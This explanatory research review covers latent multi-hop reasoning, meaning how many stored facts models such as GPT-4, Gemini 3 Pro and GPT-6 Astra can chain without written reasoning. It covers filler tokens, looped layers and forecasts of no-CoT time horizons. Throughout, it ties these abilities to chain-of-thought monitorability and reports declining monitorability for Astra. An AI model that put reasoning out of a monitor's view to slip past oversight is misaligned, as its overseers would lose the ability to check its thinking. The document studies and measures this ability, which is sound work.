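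Any one model must have a limit on how many steps it can take without writing them down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that in a standard transformer, any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the written reasoning. Researchers have to measure how many stored facts a model can chain in one pass through its layers, because theory doesn't determine the number.

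### Numbers as bridges

Greenblatt used real facts that models learn in pretraining. Every chain starts from a question whose answer is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, someone's age at death or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. That number, N, then identifies an item in a list, such as the element with atomic number N, the Nth state to join the Union, or the person who won a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 + N.

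One two-hop question is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A further hop can go from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from an award winner to the day or year they were born.

Numbers are useful bridge entities because the connections they make are arbitrary. Writers have little reason to mention Tesla's death and radon together, so a model is unlikely to have learned a direct link between them. Each type of question also has many possible intermediate and final answers, so always guessing the most common answer scores below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases that are almost names, such as "the 17th US president". That phrase appears so often with Andrew Johnson's name that a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

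The 5% figure accounts only for guessing, not other shortcuts. Greenblatt did not search training data for documents that mention both ends of a chain, as Yang, Kassner and colleagues did for SOCRATES. But Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that is presumably decent at guessing, scored very low on two-hop questions, so easy shortcuts can't be common.

### From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro

GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions, in line with the 6% to 7% that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored on the SOCRATES questions about years, which resemble Greenblatt's questions about award winners. It answered 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. Claude Opus 4 reached 31% on two hops and 7% on three, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four hops.

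Gemini's failure on four-hop questions looks more like a limit than a gradual build-up of errors. Its score fell from 60% on two hops to 34% on three. If the fourth hop had reduced it by the same proportion, Gemini would have scored about 19%, well above guessing. The comparison is rough because the four-hop questions use a somewhat different mix of links.

Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but it charges less for Opus 4.5, so the newer model may be smaller. If so, scale and generation had opposite effects on the result.

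In another of Greenblatt's tests, which grew out of a forecast by the researcher Leo Gao, models did much worse when a look-up depended on the result of an earlier step. Models first had to add two numbers from memory, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. A model can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them. In a harder version, models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, and the scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The extra look-up is easy by itself, but it can't start until the model has finished the addition.

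Opus 4.5 was also the model that could follow most four-hop chains when Greenblatt put the look-up tables in the prompt. It can therefore take several steps in sequence without writing them down, but it has much more trouble when each step requires recalling a fact from its weights.

Gemini's scores carry an extra risk of being too high because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning. To discourage reasoning, Greenblatt started the reply for the model, limited its output to 20 tokens, and put 20 solved examples in the prompt, which made Gemini much less likely to reason. Two results suggest that Gemini wasn't using hidden reasoning. Removing the token limit changed its scores little, and it scored near chance on four-hop questions, which written reasoning would have made easy. Greenblatt puts the chance of a serious overestimate at slightly under 10%. The unusual set-up may also have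 made Gemini do worse than it could.

The narrow range of question types is a bigger problem. All the questions go through numbers and a few lists, and changing the lists changes the ranking. Greenblatt made an easier two-hop set by keeping only the questions about states and elements, whose facts seemed better known. Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which erased Gemini's large lead. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini led on the full set because it is much better at recalling who won which award.

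### What filler tokens add

The higher scores for Opus 4 and Gemini depend on filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. The models still had to begin their replies with the answer.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

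Repeating the question several times helped about as much as counting. The ability to benefit from such extra tokens seems fairly recent. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that commercial models gained nothing when a row of dots replaced their chain of thought.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens inside two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they process filler. (Outsiders can't inspect the internal vectors of Claude or Gemini.) The table gives the models' accuracy on four kinds of task, without and with filler.

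| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one stored fact | 54% → 72% | |
| Add two stored facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter from the name of a capital or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because the model can't use the question while processing text that comes before it. Large models don't always benefit from filler. Qwen 3 480B gained 4 points on the letter questions and nothing on addition.

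To see what the models were computing, Brauer and colleagues converted the internal vectors at each filler token into next-token probabilities, much as Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues had done for bridge entities. When DeepSeek V3 added two stored facts correctly, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second appeared later. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum didn't, so the model had usually recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

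The researchers then checked whether the answer depended on this content. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied what the model had stored at the filler tokens of the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer. The filler tokens therefore contribute to the answer, though most of the time the second question still had enough influence to keep the first question's answer from ranking top.

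Filler does not seem to work like written reasoning. The equation task requires a model to calculate several values in turn. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 formed these values in successively higher layers at the answer position. With 25 dots of filler, it formed them in the same layer order but at positions spread across the dots. When it wrote out its steps, it formed each value just before the token that stated it. Brauer and colleagues base this comparison on averaged patterns from one task and don't treat it as proof that the methods differ.

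The pattern fits the layer-by-layer account of chaining, in which filler lets a model do more computation but doesn't add layers. That would also help explain why Gemini stayed near chance on four hops even with 300 filler numbers. But none of the four tasks chains two stored facts the way Greenblatt's questions do, so nobody has yet seen how filler helps with those questions.

### From Einstein's birthplace to a chemical element

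Subramani wrote 24 prompts for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and ran each one 20 or 50 times per model. The models were instructed to give the final answer on the first token. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

The most informative prompts are four versions of one chain. The longest asks the model to find the city where Einstein was born, the longest river flowing through it, the national capital farthest downstream on that river, the inventor whose name that capital's airport bears, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. Each shorter version supplies one more of the intermediate answers. (Subramani left the final answers out of the post so that future models would not learn them.)

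| The question supplies | Steps left | Samples per model | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 6 | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 20 | 100% | 30% |

Astra's scores fall as the chain gets longer, but not evenly. Scores starting from the Danube and from Ulm differ by four answers out of 50, which could easily be chance. Starting from Einstein instead of Ulm lowers the score by 42 points, which is far too much for chance. Einstein's birthplace is so well known that a model as capable as Astra has almost certainly learned it, so the model seems unable to take another step without writing it down.

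Astra's 20%, or four correct answers out of 20, could be partly luck. A surname usually has between 4 and 12 letters, so the answer is almost always one of nine elements. Picking one of them at random would be right about 11% of the time, which is too low to explain the scores of 62% and above.

The step counts in the table are also less exact than they look, because a model can skip steps. Few airports are named after inventors (Budapest's honours a composer), so "inventor" and "Danube" together might suggest the right airport before the model has worked out which capital is farthest downstream. If Astra had relied entirely on this shortcut, its score should have dropped little when the question gave the Danube instead of Belgrade, but it dropped 30 points.

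In another pair of prompts, the longer question was no harder. The shorter one asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. The longer one identifies the grain through the drink's country, and the country by its flag. Astra got both right every time, while Sol scored 0% and 5%. The extra clues may add little difficulty because Japan, sake and the grain are so closely associated.

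Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops when at least one involves a fairly rare fact, and that Sol can manage two or three. This is a reasonable first impression, but repeating a prompt 50 times measures how consistently a model answers it, not how well the model does on 50 different questions. Several of the 24 prompts are also versions of the same chain. Sol did badly on all the prompts that Subramani picked out as most instructive, so those prompts may exaggerate the typical difference between the two models.

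Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, as the software developer Willison points out, so these tests depend on the model following the instruction to answer immediately. It appears to follow it reliably. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a similar instruction at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of 71,000 samples.

That study mainly concerns how long tasks would take a person, but it also includes a look-up task with chains of up to ten hops. Astra got all 1,000 questions right, while the older GPT-5.5 got 63%. If the task supplies the links in the prompt, as its name suggests, ten hops don't necessarily require ten sequential steps. A model that can see A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E can join the first two links and the last two at the same time, then join the results. Each round doubles the length of the chain it can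 cover, so four rounds are enough for ten hops. A model can't do this as easily with facts in its weights, because the question doesn't mention B, C or D and the model has to find each one before it can look up the next.

Astra might manage more steps on stored facts with filler tokens, which Subramani's prompts didn't include. On competition mathematics, 500 counting tokens raised its score from 77% to 89%. The look-up task left no room for improvement, and on one other numerical test, just ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

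### Looped transformers

Astra's jump attracted particular attention because of the reports that it uses looped layers. A looped transformer may repeat all of its layers, also called blocks, or only some of them. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026, which sends each token through its 22 blocks twice. If a model has L blocks and runs a fraction f of them r times, then

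number of blocks a token passes through = L × [1 + f(r − 1)]

For Nanbeige this gives 22 × [1 + 1 × (2 − 1)] = 44. A model that ran only the middle half of its blocks twice would have 1.5 times its original depth. Looping saves the memory needed for extra weights, but the second pass still has to be computed, so Nanbeige takes about as much computation to run as a model with 44 separate blocks.

OpenAI has not published Astra's design. In a September 2026 *Fortune* article, Kahn writes that OpenAI used looping for part of the model, and that its researchers said they had limited it to keep the model's reasoning readable. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to Astra, calls it "lightly looped". Raschka thinks some form of looping is highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it.

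In the clearest official statement, which Raschka quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This depth is the number of operations that have to happen one after another to produce a token. The statement is consistent with looping, but also with an ordinary model that has up to twice as many layers as GPT-4.

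### Could twice the depth explain the jump?

GPT-4 scored no better than guessing on three hops, so doubling its depth alone might add a hop or two, but not make chains of four or five reliable. Subramani suggests that looping helps more than the extra depth implies, because a second pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers. Looping also carries the model's whole internal vector back to the start, and that vector holds much more information than a single written token.

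A simple calculation shows how strong the first effect could be. Suppose that a model stores each fact once, at a random height in its stack, and that in one pass it can use facts only in ascending order. A chain of k facts then works in a single pass if all of them happen to be in the right order. If the model runs the whole stack twice, the chain works as long as the order goes back down no more than once. The probabilities are

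one pass: 1 / k!

two passes: (2^k − k) / k!

| Facts in the chain | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 23% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 8% |

A second pass through the same layers makes a four-fact chain twelve times as likely to work. An ordinary model with twice as many layers but one copy of each fact would gain nothing, because its facts would be no more likely to be stored in the right order. Two models of equal depth could therefore differ greatly at chaining.

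The calculation leaves out that large models probably store well-known facts in several places, which would raise the figures for one pass. It also leaves out the possibility that OpenAI looped only part of Astra, in which case the second pass would reach only some of the facts. The 0% scores of Balesni and colleagues' models on newly taught chains also suggest that layer order can't be the whole problem. The calculation shows only that looping could produce a jump of this kind.

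OpenAI gives a different explanation. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that as pretraining improves, models become much smarter even without any verbalised reasoning. He was explaining why OpenAI can rely less on reading its models' reasoning, not why Astra does well on multi-hop questions. Astra's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model this way. In the statement Raschka quotes, Pachocki also wrote that this trend does not depend on architectural changes.

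Subramani objects that greater intelligence isn't an explanation, because some specific mechanism must let Astra retrieve more facts in sequence. That is fair, but better pretraining could supply one. The model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* needed practice at using facts as second hops. A larger or better chosen training set could give a model that practice with more facts, and so put copies of them where the later layers could use them. Greenblatt's results also show a sixfold rise on two-hop questions between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, well before Astra. Google hasn't published Gemini's design, but if it is an ordinary transformer, training alone can produce very large gains.

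Raschka also credits Astra's success mainly to better training methods and data, and expects looping to have helped only "a bit". He cites SMELT, a set of experiments from September 2026 on models with up to 54 billion parameters. At the same computation per token, the looped models needed an estimated 7% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. That saving is much smaller than the 50% to 90% reduction in computing power that Kahn reports from other studies.

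But Raschka is discussing Astra's performance as a whole, and Subramani only its performance on multi-hop questions. Training loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little text requires a model to chain several obscure facts before predicting the next word. Looping could therefore greatly improve chaining while barely changing the average loss. Another experiment Raschka describes, from *Beyond Parameters* (2025), is consistent with this. Running the same blocks again barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems.

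On current evidence, looping plausibly explains part of Astra's advantage, and better training probably explains part of it too. Looping is hard to dismiss altogether because, in small experiments by Kohli and colleagues, it let models complete chains of facts that ordinary training never combined. Only OpenAI could settle this for Astra, by training a version without loops on the same data.

Astra's scores on other tasks are weaker evidence about whether looping is responsible. If it were, Astra should have improved more on tasks with many sequential steps than on tasks that mostly need knowledge. Compared with GPT-5.5, it gained 37 points on the look-up task and 56 on a test of causal reasoning, but only 8 or 9 on two sets of questions at the level of British A-level exams. But the pattern isn't consistent, since Astra also gained 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test that needs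 a lot of knowledge, and only 6 on sudoku, which needs many steps. One commenter on these results cites a post by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and describes Astra's skills without written reasoning as "unusually lopsided".

### Better chaining or better recall?

In 2024, Yang, Kassner and colleagues compared models only on questions whose individual facts all the models knew. Neither Greenblatt nor Subramani did this, so some of the differences they found between models could come from better recall of those facts.

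Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 on the single facts, and it got 99.7% of them right. It also answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could reason in writing. Missing knowledge therefore explains almost none of its failures, and its raw score is very close to its latent composability. Greenblatt doesn't report the same check for GPT-4, Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro.

At least some of the improvement since GPT-4 must be in chaining, because a lack of knowledge alone can't plausibly explain GPT-4's low score. Gemini 3 Pro combines at least 60% of the pairs of facts it knows, and more than that if it doesn't know every pair in the test. If GPT-4 combined the facts it knew equally well, its 9.7% would mean that it knew both facts for at most 16% of the questions (0.097 / 0.60). That is hard to believe of a model that could presumably recite much of the periodic table and many Oscar winners.

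The comparison between Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro is much less reliable. Their scores were nearly the same on the better-known facts, so Gemini's lead on the full set could come mostly from its better knowledge of award winners.

Subramani also didn't test the facts individually, but the shorter versions of the chain partly make up for this. Astra always succeeded when the question began with Belgrade, so it must have learned every fact needed from there on. That leaves in doubt only the three facts that lead from Einstein to Belgrade, which are in any encyclopedia. Sol has presumably learned those too, along with the name of Belgrade's airport and the first dozen elements, yet it answered even the shortest version correctly only 30% of the time. Missing facts probably don't explain this, though Sol may be worse at counting the letters in a word it hasn't written.

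A model can also know some facts better than others. Opus 4 did much better on two-hop questions when the facts were more familiar, though it may well have known most of the less familiar ones too. A model might answer a single question correctly by using nearly all its layers to retrieve the fact, which would leave too few for the next step. Massoli and colleagues found that models with more facts to store retrieved them in later layers. Stronger recall could therefore be one way models get better at chaining, and checking only whether a model gets the single facts right would miss it.

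Such a check would still be worth doing and would take little work, because the chain from Einstein to the element has only six links and each could be tested with the same instruction to answer at once.

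## What forecasts does the trend evidence support?

Newer frontier models will probably keep getting better at chaining facts without writing out the steps. The evidence is too limited to show how fast they will improve, and it doesn't show that model size is the cause. For reversal, there is no long-term trend to extend yet.

### A forecast that has come due

In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without chain of thought. Gao turned this into two questions on Manifold, a prediction market. The first, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, was whether a model could add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Euler's age at death by 2026. The second was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. At one point, traders put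 the chance of success on the first question at 49%.

Gao's rules required a model that was recognisably a transformer, with only minor design changes, because the aim was to find out what more computing power and data would do for existing kinds of model. Gao also asked people not to post the answer, so that no model could learn it from the page.

When Greenblatt tried the first question, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the sum right in all 128 attempts. On the second question, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without them. Greenblatt concluded that Gao had been wrong and that both questions should resolve to yes.

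The first result is clear, but a sum like this hardly tests chaining. Models are generally better at adding several facts than at following the same number of hops. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six numbers from memory, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although the median total was 288.

The second question does require chaining, but it was an unusually easy example. Gemini scored 80% on it, but only 36% on Greenblatt's wider set of such questions. Scores also depend on the prompt. On the wider set of sums, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when the prompt gave each question once with no solved examples, and 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. Greenblatt thinks Gao's rules probably didn't allow solved examples, which most of the Gemini tests used. A forecast about what models "can" do should therefore specify how testers may prompt them, and use more than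 one question.

Gao's prediction was reasonable in early 2023, when the best evidence was that the compositionality gap had not shrunk as GPT-3 grew. The prediction failed within three years, which is a good reason to be careful about pessimistic forecasts based on a flat trend.

### Reasoning without writing, measured in minutes

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, describes a much broader trend. It summarizes research they published with colleagues in June 2026. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

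The researchers then estimated how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of the times came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The no-CoT time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time.

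GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, so if it starts at h₀, then after d days it is

h(d) = h₀ × 2^(d / 373)

On this trend, Ward and colleagues projected about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which means the horizon multiplies by between about 4.5 and 1.44 each year. After four years, forecasts from the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 100. Using only questions with measured human times gives a similar doubling time of 349 days, but widens the interval to between 166 days and more than five years.

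As a check, the researchers also measured difficulty by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days. Models have become able to do more without writing out their reasoning by both measures, so that finding doesn't depend on the estimates of human time.

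Horizons for models that can write out their reasoning have grown about twice as fast. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that these horizons doubled every 182 days on software tasks. Ward and colleagues think the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning.

A time horizon can't be converted into a number of hops. A person who knew the facts could answer most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions in well under a minute. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5, usually failed even the three-step version of Subramani's chain. Retrieving facts one after another seems to be harder for models than human completion times suggest, so a horizon of several minutes doesn't mean a model can follow every chain a person could finish in that time.

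### The dispute over Astra's horizon

GPT-6 Astra broke with this trend within months. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. If the earlier projection of 7 minutes refers to the start of 2028, the trend line was at about 2.9 minutes in September 2026 and would reach 15 minutes in early 2029 and 40 minutes in mid-2030.

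Astra's estimate is much less certain than this comparison implies, because the benchmarks were too easy for the model. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the run. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted horizon for 50% success was 2.5 hours, but the curve was so flat (β = 0.28) that this figure means little. Raising the success rate by five percentage points at every task length would double the horizon. The same curve puts the horizon for 80% success at only one minute.

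To get a more sensible estimate, the researchers added 10 hypothetical benchmarks with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. The estimate depends heavily on how many they add. The table shows their results when the shortest hypothetical tasks take two hours. The horizons are medians from repeatedly resampling the data, so the first one differs from the fitted 2.5 hours.

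| Hypothetical benchmarks | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

One commenter objected that the data don't justify the zeros, and that Astra might well solve about half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. The researchers replied that the original curve is also uninformative when a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles.

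Both have a point. The curve fitted to the real data implies that Astra could solve, without writing anything down, about a third of tasks that take a person 32 hours, which is very hard to believe. But assuming a score of exactly zero on two-hour tasks is also extreme. The curve fitted with those zeros added doesn't match that assumption, since it gives Astra a 26% chance of solving such tasks.

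The lower limit is more dependable because it stays between 7 and 13 minutes in every row of the table. Leaving out the benchmarks where Astra's results barely vary gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because the excluded benchmarks were the easiest for Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes, using only mathematics. Astra has therefore probably passed the 7 minutes projected for 2028, but nobody can say by how much.

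A tenfold rise in the horizon may also be easier at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the estimated rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra falls in that easier range. METR's systems could write out their reasoning, so the pattern may not hold for no-CoT tests. If it does, the next tenfold rise will be harder.

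Growth rates seem more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in METR's human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while one plausible kind of error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, all the horizons rise together and the growth rate stays the same. This helps little with Astra, where the problem is a lack of long tasks, which affects the newest model most.

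Only one of the pooled benchmarks clearly involves chains of facts: the look-up task on which the score rose from 63% to 100%. The prompt supplies the facts for that task, so it doesn't measure how well either model chains facts from its weights.

### A line through the two-hop scores

Greenblatt's scores measure latent chaining directly, so it is tempting to extend them. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to 18 November 2025, answered 60%. A straight line through these percentages gives almost exactly 100% at the end of 2027 and 118% a year later. Forecasters avoid such impossible results by using log-odds:

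log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The log-odds of the score are ln(0.097 / 0.903) = −2.23 for GPT-4 and ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 for Gemini 3 Pro. That is a rise of 2.64 in 2.68 years, or about 1.0 a year. If the log-odds keep rising at that rate, they will reach 2.49 by the end of 2027, which is a score of about 92%.

But the same line gives 48% for Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025 and scored 31%. Opus 4 was about nine months behind the line. Its successor, Opus 4.5, came out in the same month as Gemini 3 Pro and did even worse. Choosing a different pair of models changes the forecast a great deal:

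| Scores used | Rise in log-odds per year | Forecast for the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Opus 4 | 0.65 | 71% |
| GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro | 0.98 | 92% |
| Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro | 2.45 | over 99% |
| Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, better-known facts | 0.08 | 57% |

The last two rows use the same models on different sets of facts. The forecast also depends on the choice of prompt. If we use Gemini's score without filler, which is 46%, the line from GPT-4 gives 81%.

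Fitting one line to all three models gives a forecast of 87%, with an 80% prediction interval from 20% to over 99%. The 95% interval covers nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. The intervals are this wide because three points leave only one degree of freedom for estimating how far models typically fall from the line. They are also valid only if the models are random draws around a steady trend, but each model reflects a particular company's choices.

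Scores near chance are also hard to extrapolate. GPT-4's 3.9% on three-hop questions is no better than guessing, so its real ability to chain three facts could be zero or slightly above, and a line through that point has no meaningful slope. On four hops, every model was at or near chance, so nobody could have fitted a trend. Ten months after Gemini 3 Pro, Astra completed four steps of Subramani's chain 70% of the time. The questions were different, but the result shows that an ability can appear with little warning in earlier scores. Yao and colleagues' small models also stayed near zero until they had enough training, then improved abruptly.

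The two-hop line gives about 77% for a model released in September 2026. Running Greenblatt's questions on Astra would be an easy way to test whether the line is still roughly right. Given how well Astra did on longer chains, 77% may well be too low.

### Newer models are not just larger ones

Even a good fit across generations would not show what larger models can do. If size has a steady effect, the change in log-odds between two models can be written as

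change = a × (change in log size) + b

where b covers data, training methods and design. The two-hop scores give a change of 2.64, but OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a and b are also unknown. Many combinations would fit equally well, including one in which Gemini is the smaller model.

In Khandelwal and Pavlick's results for Llama 3, the share of questions that the models composed rose from 28% to 61% between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. This gives a rough estimate for a of about 0.53 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, size alone could explain the rise from GPT-4 to Gemini only if Gemini had almost 90,000 times as many parameters. The Llama models had stopped improving by 70 billion parameters, but assigning the whole gain to that smaller range still gives a factor of about 3,000. The tests used different tasks,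 and the Llama scores may include answers reached by shortcuts, but these factors are so large that something other than size must account for much of the improvement.

A trend across model generations can change abruptly, as it did for pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, without any written reasoning, so it is closer to latent ability than most benchmarks are. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same body of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. A forecast based on the earlier models would have underestimated the later rate by a factor of about seven.

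The trend broke between Gemini 3 Pro and Astra. If latent chaining improves as pretraining loss falls, which nobody has tested, a trend line based on models released before 2026 would underestimate OpenAI's later models.

Forecasting from the new rate would also be risky. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a LessWrong forum user, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and use much more computing power within a few months. On this account, some of the acceleration is catching up and won't continue at the same rate. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim that it is certain.

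Pretraining loss doesn't capture all of the progress between generations either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. This stage can make a large difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

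Data may matter most for chaining, because chaining depends heavily on whether training has given a model practice at combining facts. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public datasets and model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The ten benchmarks they used were fairly easy and didn't specifically test latent chaining. They also used far less computing power than a frontier model needs, so the balance between data and recipes could be different at the frontier.

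It may not be possible to separate the effects of model size and newer methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large models more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. The equation above would then need a term for the interaction between size and method, and comparing small models would miss much of the method's benefit.

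Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That date falls between the releases of GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so a single straight line may not fit that period. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the faster growth came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. A line from an OpenAI model to a Google one therefore mixes progress over time with differences between the companies.

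The trend also depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML V2, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. No-CoT questions are also unlike the tasks that companies now mainly train for, so latent chaining need not follow the general trend in capabilities.

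### What would make a series?

The reversal tests of 2023 and 2026 are too different to be combined into a trend. Within WikiProfile, the gap for OpenAI's models without thinking stayed at about 9 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.2. But these models all came out within about eight months in 2025, too short a period to support a forecast for several years ahead.

A proper series of tests would use the same private questions, prompts and scoring for every model. For reversal, testers could repeat a sound version of the celebrity test on each new model. For chaining, they would need chains long enough that the best models still fail some. They would have to test each model before its developer withdrew it, or rely on developers to keep old models available.

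The number of models needed to measure the trend depends on how widely their scores scatter around it. The scatter estimated from the three two-hop scores is about 0.55 in log-odds, but three points are too few to be confident in that figure. If it is about right, measuring the yearly rise to within 0.2 log-odds would take about 40 models spread evenly over three years, or about 10 spread evenly over six. Lengthening the period helps more than adding models, because the same scatter changes the slope less over a longer period.

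Separating the effects of size and generation would require a different set of models. A developer could train several sizes of model on an old dataset and the same sizes on a new one, without changing the design or the training method. It could then measure the effect of scale within each dataset and the effect of data at each size. To test looped layers, it would train the same set of models again with loops. Doing this at frontier scale would be expensive, but companies already train smaller models to plan their large ones, and they could test those on a few thousand extra questions at little cost.
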